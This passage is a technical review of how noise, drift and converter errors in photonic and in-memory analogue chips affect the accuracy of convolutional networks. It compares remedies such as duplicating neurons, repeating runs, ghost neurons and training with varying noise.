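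Drift changes the weights after they are written to the device. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of material, the conductances decay and all the outputs of an array shrink together. A single digital gain can correct this shared shrinkage, as Karfakis and Gupta do, but not the differences between cells. Temperature also changes a device's behaviour over time, so a measured noise variance may be wrong hours later.

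Converters clip any value outside their range. Widening the range avoids clipping but makes the steps coarser. Many arrays share one range among all their columns. If most columns need a range of ±4 and one column needs ±16, a 6-bit converter set for the largest column has steps of 0.5 instead of 0.125, and its rounding variance is 16 times higher. Clipping always reduces a value's magnitude, so, like the ReLU shift, it moves the mean and doesn't average out.

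Analogue sums can depend on the order of the additions, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* reports for the BrainScaleS-2 platform. Saturation is one possible cause. In a circuit that saturates at 1, adding 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8 in that order gives 0.2, while adding 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8 gives 0.8. The variance calculation assumes exact sums, so it can't represent this effect.

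Noise on real chips is also not always Gaussian. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* that the usual noise models miss much of the behaviour of analogue memory chips. Training with a more detailed noise model raised image classification accuracy by up to 5.3%. Noise outliers matter most for images with large margins, because Gaussian noise of the same variance would almost never change their predicted class.

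### Convolutional networks on optical chips

*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented optical system. Its chip uses light to multiply nine inputs by a 9×3 grid of weights. The chip computes the convolutions and the fully connected layer, and a computer does the ReLU and max pooling.

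They measured the error of matrix multiplications as the average length of the error vector divided by the average length of the correct result. The error was 19.4% for a single run and 10.9% for the average of four runs. With more averaging it levelled off near 3%, which they attribute mostly to imperfectly set weights. A random part of 19.2% and a fixed part of 3% would nearly match these figures, giving 10.0% after four runs. Treating the whole single-run error as noise relative to the signal gives an equivalent intensity of 0.019, about 19 times that of the strongest noise in the older optical device.

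They tested two networks:

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2, with 16 and 32 filters | 4, with 32, 64, 64 and 128 filters |
| Inputs to the readout layer | 1,568 | 8,192 |
| Accuracy with single runs | 91% | – |
| Accuracy with four runs averaged | 98.1% | 72.0% (on 400 images) |

The calculation roughly estimates the noise in the MNIST scores. If each of the three weighted layers adds 19.4% relative noise and passes on all the squared relative noise it receives, the scores have 34% relative noise. Averaging four runs reduces this to 19%. The fast mode's seven-point loss of accuracy is therefore plausible, but a proper prediction would need the margins.

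Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned both networks with simulated noise, so an engineer should expect lower accuracy from a network that hasn't been fine-tuned this way. The CIFAR-10 result has a standard error of about 2.2 points because it comes from only 400 images.

They attribute the larger loss on CIFAR-10 mainly to tiling. When the computer adds $K$ partial sums, independent errors grow as $\sqrt K$, as does the signal if the partial sums are uncorrelated. A fixed error shared by all the tiles grows as $K$ and eventually dominates. The readout layer of the CIFAR-10 network needs more than 900 tiles per output, and computing that layer digitally raised accuracy by 6%. If all of the 3% fixed error were shared, it would exceed the random error of the averaged mode after about ten tiles. Since the network still worked, most of the fixed error probably differs from tile to tile.

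Other photonic chips ran smaller parts of simpler networks. *Scalable intensity-based photonic matrix-vector multiplication processor using single-wavelength time-division-multiplexed signals* (2025) describes a chip that computed 32 filters of 3×3 weights for handwritten digits, while a computer ran the other layers. Accuracy on the 1,500 test images was 93.47%, compared with 94.93% in software, a difference of 22 images. In *A photonic integrated processor for multiple parallel computational tasks* (2025), accuracy fell from 93.48% to 91.75%, and the 12 feature maps had an average root mean square error of 0.159. The paper attributes the loss to noise and unstable optical components. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) reports 92.14% on MNIST, 1.55% below software.

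Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026), in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, designed a network that also performs pooling and activation with light. It reached 94.49% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.45% for its digital model. This loss of about three points is roughly twice that of the other photonic chips. A larger loss would be expected if noise enters at more steps, but the networks differ too much for a firm comparison.

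These chips don't yet provide the energy savings that make analogue hardware attractive. Meyer and colleagues estimate that their prototype performs 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 5.65 trillion for a current NVIDIA processor. The prototype is less efficient because its converters and amplifiers use most of its power.

### Convolutional networks in memory arrays

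Xiao and colleagues simulated copying the trained weights of ResNet-50 into memory arrays without retraining. The errors of $N$ cells in a column add up to $\sqrt N$ times the error of one cell, so precise weights alone don't guarantee a precise sum. Splitting each weight over several cells therefore helped less than earlier designs had assumed. Making the conductance proportional to the size of the weight helped much more, because most trained weights are small and cells with low conductance usually have smaller errors.

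Karfakis and Gupta's 2026 simulations include more of the errors described above. They model rounding, clipping, programming errors, read noise and drift in phase-change memory and in resistive memory (ReRAM), one day after programming. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, over three random seeds with 8-bit converters. The corrected networks have the same weights, written in a different mathematical form without retraining.

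| Network | Memory | Unmodified | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Phase-change | 61.3 ± 3.1 | 73.7 ± 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Resistive | 58.1 ± 1.9 | 72.8 ± 0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Phase-change | 56.1 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Resistive | 44.9 ± 3.3 | 65.6 ± 0.2 |

ResNet-50 has a digital accuracy of 76.1%, so the unmodified network loses 15 to 18 points. The spread over seeds is also large, so two chips with the same weights could differ by several points. That is far more than the 0.14% difference between runs on the adiabatic chip, although the tasks and devices are different.

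Physical chips with very small networks do better. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* describes a resistive memory chip that detects whether a picture contains a person. It runs a version of MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, with about 36,000 weights. Its accuracy was 80.36%, the same as that of a software model with 4-bit weights, so the comparison excludes any accuracy lost by rounding the weights to 4 bits. *A mixed-precision memristor and SRAM compute-in-memory AI processor* reports an accuracy loss of less than 0.45% for a ResNet, on a chip that assigns each part of a network to analogue or digital units according to how sensitive that part is to error.

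### Reliability by network and task

Small networks on easy tasks usually lose one to three points of accuracy on analogue hardware, but their accuracy in software is often modest to begin with. *A Fully Integrated Analog Processing in Memory System* (2026) reports a loss of 3.91 points on MNIST, but the chip's accuracy was 72.93%, far below the 92% that a single weighted layer can reach in software. An engineer should therefore compare a device with both its own software version and the best digital network available.

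Larger tasks tolerate less error. Demirkiran and colleagues found that low-precision converters reduced accuracy at smaller array sizes for ResNet-50 on ImageNet than for a two-layer network on MNIST. But depth and size alone don't determine the loss of accuracy. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations with resistive memory, ResNet-18 lost about 25 percentage points from its usual digital accuracy of about 70%, while the deeper ResNet-50 lost 18.

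Fagbohungbe and Qian (2020), in *Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices*, found even larger differences between designs when they added Gaussian noise to the weights of trained ImageNet networks. They give the noise as a percentage of the standard deviation of each layer's weights. The accuracies are probably top-5, meaning that an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores.

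| Network | Weights | No noise | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 93% | 92% | 69% | 24% |
| ShuffleNet | 2.3 million | 89% | 12% | 1% | 1% |

Fagbohungbe and Qian attribute the differences to the number of weights, since a larger network can spread its knowledge over more of them. Another explanation is batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 and ShuffleNet have and VGG-16 does not. The study also added noise to the batch normalisation parameters, at least in its layer-by-layer tests. Many devices would compute batch normalisation digitally or merge it into the weights, so ShuffleNet may be less fragile on real hardware than its collapse in the study suggests.

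None of these systems has been used to test the variance calculation directly. The optical study by Meyer and colleagues comes closest, because it measured the device's noise and the accuracy of whole networks, but it didn't predict the variance of the scores. A direct test would involve running each test image a few hundred times on the chip, using a convolutional network trained without noise, and comparing the variance of the gap between the top two scores with the value calculated from the chip's measured noise.

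## Reducing the noise that reaches the output

If the predicted noise is too strong for the network's margins, engineers can average it out, subtract it or retrain the network to tolerate it. They usually try averaging and subtracting first because these keep the trained weights.

A stronger signal is worth trying first if the device can carry one, because it can reduce relative error more than averaging does for the same energy. Suppose a photonic chip's output is 1 and its detector adds thermal noise of variance 0.01, a relative error of 10%. Averaging four runs reduces the error to 5%. Using four times as much light in one run takes about the same optical energy, but raises the output to 4 without changing the noise, which reduces the error to 2.5%. If shot noise dominates, both methods give 5%. More light doesn't help against multiplicative noise, which grows in proportion to the signal,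 or once the detector saturates.

### Copies and repeated runs

Neuron duplication replaces one neuron with $m$ copies that receive the same input, and the next layer uses the average of their outputs. If each copy adds independent noise of variance $v$, the addition and scaling rules give

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} y_k\Big) = \frac{1}{m^2}\,(m\,v) = \frac{v}{m}.$$

The standard deviation falls only by $\sqrt m$, so halving the noise takes four copies and reducing it tenfold takes 100.

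Duplication with $m$ copies reduces the variance by a factor of $m$, so three copies leave a third of the original variance. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* derives this factor, and its simulations with two and four copies confirmed that the signal-to-noise ratio rises by $\sqrt m$. Maksimov and colleagues cite that paper but give the factor as $m^2$. The error may come from the $1/m^2$ that appears in an intermediate step of the cited derivation, as it does in the formula above.

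Accuracy tests also fit a reduction in variance by a factor of $m$. Semenova and Brunner used 3, 5, 10 and 20 copies of each hidden neuron in their network with 20 sigmoid neurons. Without copies, noise barely affected accuracy up to a standard deviation of 0.2. Dividing the variance by $m$ should raise this limit to $0.2\sqrt{10} = 0.63$ for ten copies, and the network with ten copies was robust up to 0.5. Dividing it by $m^2$ would have raised the limit to 2, beyond the strongest noise they tested.

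Duplicating neurons needs no retraining. The engineer gives every copy the original incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights by $m$, the number of copies. However, duplication needs more hardware. Semenova and Brunner's network has 15,880 weights, and ten copies of each hidden neuron raise that to 158,800. If two successive layers both have $m$ copies of each neuron, the matrix between them needs $m^2$ times as many weights, unless a circuit averages the copies first.

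Repeated execution runs the same components $m$ times and averages the results. It also divides the variance of independent noise by $m$, but it requires more time and energy instead of more components. The two methods differ in the other errors they reduce.

| Error | $m$ copies, one run | One copy, $m$ runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated noise in the layer | Variance divided by $m$ | Variance divided by $m$ |
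| Correlated noise in the layer | No change | Variance divided by $m$, if the noise changes between runs |
| Fixed errors that differ between components | Partly average out | No change |
| Noise from earlier layers | No change | Variance divided by $m$, if the earlier layers run again too |

In both methods, the engineer should average before a ReLU where possible, to limit the shift in the mean.

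### Which layers to average

Maksimov and colleagues added noise to one hidden layer at a time and gave that layer three copies of each neuron. With noise after the sigmoid, accuracy improved but stayed below the noise-free level, and the improvement was smaller for earlier layers. With additive noise before the sigmoid, three copies brought accuracy almost back to the noise-free level.

They warn that later weights can cancel the benefit of duplicating only the first hidden layer, and advise duplicating all the later layers too, even those without noise. For weak noise, however, using three copies of the first layer cuts its contribution to the output variance to a third, whatever the later weights are. If the later gains are large, that third can still change many answers.

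On a real device, the later layers also add noise. By the earlier estimate, the three hidden layers of the 20-20-20 network contribute 21, 25 and 24 per unit of noise variance, a total of 70. Tripling only the first layer reduces the total to 56, while tripling all three reduces it to 23. Duplicating a later layer therefore helps if that layer is noisy, but has no effect if it is noise-free, because identical neurons with identical inputs then give identical outputs.

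The engineer can calculate how to divide a fixed number of runs or copies. Suppose layer $l$ contributes variance $v_l$ to the gap between the top two scores, and each run of the layer costs $c_l$. With $n_l$ runs, the total variance is $\sum_l v_l/n_l$, and for a fixed total cost it is smallest when

$$n_l \propto \sqrt{v_l / c_l}.$$

If two layers take the same compute per run and contribute variances of 0.09 and 0.01 to the output noise, averaging four runs of each leaves a total variance of 0.025. Averaging six runs of the first and two of the second takes the same total compute and leaves 0.020.

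Borras and colleagues tested a similar rule on networks trained without noise. They measured each layer's midpoint noise level with Walking Noise and made the layer's number of runs inversely proportional to it. For weak noise, this matches the formula above with equal costs, because a layer's midpoint is inversely proportional to the square root of its gain. They compared this rule with running every layer twice, using the same total number of runs and enough noise to halve the networks' advantage over guessing.

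| Network | Batch normalisation | Accuracy, two runs per layer | Accuracy, runs set by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | No | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | No | 57.2% | 62.4% |

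The gains on CIFAR-10 are only 2 to 5 points. The comparison also counts each run of a layer as using the same energy, although a large convolution can use far more than a small fully connected layer.

### Ghost neurons

Copies can't reduce correlated additive noise, because every copy has the same error. However, a neuron that carries no signal can measure that error, and the next layer can then subtract it. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* calls this a ghost neuron. It sits in the noisy layer, receives no input from earlier layers and connects to each neuron of the next layer with a weight $w_g$. With uncorrelated noise of intensity $D_U$ and correlated noise of intensity $D_C$, the next neuron's sum has variance

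$$2D_U\Big(\sum_j w_j^2 + w_g^2\Big) + 2D_C\Big(\sum_j w_j + w_g\Big)^2 .$$

Setting $w_g = -\sum_j w_j$ removes the correlated term, but the ghost neuron's own uncorrelated noise adds $2D_U(\sum_j w_j)^2$. This replaces $D_C$ with $D_U$ in front of the correlated gain, so the ghost neuron reduces the output noise only if $D_C > D_U$.

In the readout layer of the 92.32% network, the average gain is 4,851 for uncorrelated noise and 248,299 for correlated noise. At the paper's intensities of 0.0001 for uncorrelated and 0.001 for correlated noise, a ghost neuron reduces the average output variance from 498 to 51. Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the ghost neuron's own noise. Ten ghost neurons that share the weight equally reduce the average output variance to 5.9 and add ten neurons to the layer's 3,380.

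Sharing the weight also helps because the score for digit 6 needs a total ghost weight of about −1,005, while a typical weight in that layer is a little over 1, and most devices can't represent such a wide range. In a classifier, the engineer can make the ghost weights smaller by leaving in the part of the noise that moves all ten scores together, which roughly halves their typical size in this network.

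In a convolution, each filter needs one ghost weight, equal to minus the sum of its weights, which is −0.68 for the trained 3×3 filter. The ghost neuron then adds the same error to every position of the feature map, so its uncorrelated noise becomes correlated in the next layer. Using several ghost neurons therefore helps here too. With zero padding, edge positions need different ghost weights.

Semenova and Brunner tried three versions of the ghost neuron in their trained classifier. A ghost weight of −1 for every output did not reduce the noise, because the sums of the trained weights are not 1. When each ghost weight was minus the sum of that output's trained weights, accuracy no longer depended on the noise intensity. It was still lower than without noise, because a sigmoid neuron with zero input outputs 0.5, so the ghost neuron shifted each score by a different constant. Holding the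 ghost neuron's input at a large negative value brought its output close to zero, and accuracy then matched the noise-free network at every intensity. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent output zero for zero input, so they don't cause this shift.

A circuit can find the ghost weights without software. If it sets every neuron in the noisy layer to 1, each neuron in the next layer receives the sum of its weights, and the ghost weight is the negative of that sum.

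*Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* also combined ghost neurons with duplication in a network with 100 hidden neurons. Noise lowered the network's accuracy on MNIST from 97.54% to 92.97%. Using four copies of each neuron and a ghost neuron of weight −1 in the last layer raised the highest signal-to-noise ratio at the output from 25 to 100, a 16-fold reduction in variance, but raised accuracy only to 93.1%. Keeping the copies and using ghost weights of minus the sum in every layer raised accuracy to 97.49%, while the signal-to-noise ratio stayed in the same range.

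The ghost neuron in the last layer made little difference because it subtracted an error shared by all ten outputs, which doesn't affect which output is largest. Accuracy recovered only when ghost neurons cancelled the correlated noise in earlier layers, which the weights turn into different errors in different outputs. An engineer who tunes a classifier by its signal-to-noise ratio could therefore work on the wrong layer.

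Ghost neurons don't reduce multiplicative noise, because a neuron with zero output has no multiplicative error to measure. If the noise differs between groups of neurons, for example on separate arrays with separate power supplies, each group needs its own ghost neuron.

### How training with noise changes the weights

When the weights may change, the engineer can add simulated noise to the activations during training. A neuron with one output and a squared-error loss shows why this works. If its inputs have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and its target is $t$, the average loss is

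$$\Big(\sum_j w_j y_j - t\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 G ,$$

where $G$ is $\sum_j w_j^2$ for uncorrelated noise and $(\sum_j w_j)^2$ for correlated noise. Training with noise therefore penalises the same gain that amplifies the noise later. With a softmax output the penalty is more complicated, but it also favours weights that pass on less harmful noise.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 and the target is 1. Weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer with an uncorrelated gain of 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same answer with a gain of 0.5. Training with uncorrelated noise therefore moves the network towards the second pair. Maksimov and colleagues report from earlier work that the gains fell below 1 only when training included noise.

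Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, trained networks with 20 hidden sigmoid neurons on MNIST, either without noise or with hidden-layer noise of intensity 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. They then measured each network's accuracy at many noise levels.

For uncorrelated noise, moderate training noise was best. Without test noise, the network trained at an intensity of 0.1 was about as accurate as the ordinary network, at close to 90%, and it was more accurate when the test noise was strong. Training at 0.5 lowered accuracy even when the test noise was reduced. With additive noise, that network reached only about 35% in training and about 60% with reduced test noise. With multiplicative noise, it reached about 65% and 80%.

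Training with correlated additive noise gave the clearest improvement. All the networks trained this way became almost insensitive to that noise, even when it was stronger in testing than in training. This is probably because training can make the weights feeding each of the ten scores add up to the same total, so the noise shifts every score equally and can't change the answer, however strong it is. Making the ten totals equal puts only nine constraints on 200 weights. No choice of weights removes uncorrelated noise this way, because its variance in a score depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is zero only if every weight is zero.

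Training with correlated multiplicative noise made almost no difference because this noise rarely changes the order of the scores, so there is little for training to correct.

### Larger weights and batch normalisation

A network can also reduce the relative noise by making its activations larger. Borras and colleagues found this when they trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 with additive noise in one layer at a time, once with unlimited weights and once with weights limited to between −1 and 1. With batch normalisation, the average unlimited weight was 13 to 51 times larger than the limited one, depending on the layer. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.7.

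Batch normalisation makes this growth in the weights easy because it is applied after the noise is added. If a layer's weights grow tenfold, its activations grow tenfold but the added noise stays the same. Batch normalisation then scales the signal and noise down by the same factor, so later layers receive the usual signal with a tenth of the noise.

This gain may not exist on hardware. The simulated noise had a fixed size, but a device has a limited range, so engineers have to scale each layer to fit it. If the original layer filled that range, scaling the larger activations back down removes the entire advantage. The results with limited weights, which showed less robustness, are the safer guide for such a device.

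Borras and colleagues found that when strong additive and multiplicative noise occur together, the effect on training depends on which comes first. If the multiplicative noise came first, the network could still learn the zero-or-nonzero encoding described earlier, even with additive noise up to about ten times stronger. If the additive noise came first, it turned the zeros into nonzero values, and accuracy fell to chance level.

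Training with coarsely rounded activations can make a network more tolerant of noise, but it adds little once the network trains with noise. Wang and colleagues raised the midpoint noise level of LeNet-5 from 0.29 to 1.06 by training it with 8-bit numbers and a fixed, coarse step, while its accuracy without noise fell from 75% to 70%. Training with noise alone gave a midpoint of 2.59, and combining it with 8-bit numbers and a much finer step gave 2.34. Coarse rounding can also make a network unusable, as when a step size of 3 reduced VGG-11's accuracy to chance.

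### When the noise changes after training

The main objection to training with noise is that the engineer must know the noise level in advance. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, trained LeNet-5 with noise of standard deviation 1 and found that its accuracy fell short of the best achievable as the test noise moved away from that level. In real hardware, the noise level varies with temperature, supply voltage and age, and it differs between chips.

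To fix this, they draw a new noise level for each training image. For a device with measured noise $\sigma$, the levels come from a bell curve with mean $0.45\,\sigma$ and a standard deviation of about $0.4\,\sigma$, so most images get noise between zero and $1.25\,\sigma$. They score each network by the area under its accuracy curve, for noise between 0.1 and 3, as a percentage of the area under the best curve that training separately at every noise level could give. The table shows the scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

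| Measured noise $\sigma$ | Training at one noise level | Training at varying noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.3 | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.3 | 79.3% | 97.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the wider tolerance kept accuracy at the measured noise level within about a point of ordinary noisy training. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the score in the main comparison rose from 38.5% to 89.9%, but this score is not an accuracy, and it covers a very wide range of test noise. For a device whose noise drifts from 0.1 to 0.15, most of the score reflects noise levels the device will never have.

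Summ and colleagues found reason for more caution when they tested networks on a real chip, BrainScaleS-2, at 40 to 90 °C. They compared four ways of training: without noise, at one noise level, at varying noise levels, and with the forward calculation run on the chip itself. The networks' tolerance to temperature depended on the calibration used in training, which may differ from the one in use later. An engineer should therefore test a retrained network with the device's current calibration, as well as at different noise levels.

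A network can also make errors when it receives less noise than it was trained with. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical Noise Preference in RNNs*, found that recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in as inputs, can overfit to noise added before the activation function during training. The shift in the mean described earlier could cause something similar in a convolutional network. Training with noise before a ReLU adjusts the weights to the raised mean, and removing the noise lowers the mean again.

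Random noise is also a poor substitute for errors that depend on the input. In *Training Neural Networks for Execution on Approximate Hardware*, Li, Li and Gupta (2022) simulated analogue arrays with 4-bit converters. A small residual network trained for ordinary arithmetic reached 47.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and training with an accurate model of the converters raised that to 77.23%. Training with random errors that had the right mean and variance recovered only part of this improvement. Adding a short period of training on the accurate model recovered the rest, and this combination made training up to 18 times faster across the kinds of hardware they studied.

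### Choosing a remedy

The injection test shows which kind of noise changes the most answers. The table lists what to try for each kind after you check that each layer uses the device's full range.

| Main problem | If the weights must stay fixed | If the network may be retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated additive noise | Repeat or duplicate the layers that contribute most to the gap between scores | Train with varying noise around the measured level, then repeat runs if needed |
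| Uncorrelated multiplicative noise | Repeat or duplicate in the same way | Train with moderate multiplicative noise |
| Correlated additive noise | Add several ghost neurons to each affected layer, or repeat runs if the noise changes quickly | Train with this noise; its exact level matters little |
| Correlated multiplicative noise | Usually nothing for a classifier; repeat runs if the output values matter | Same as for fixed weights, since training with this noise barely helps |
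| Fixed errors | Calibrate the device or duplicate neurons on different components | Train with an accurate model of the device or on the device itself |
| Noise that drifts | Recalibrate regularly and repeat the injection test at the new noise level | Train with varying noise and test with the current calibration |
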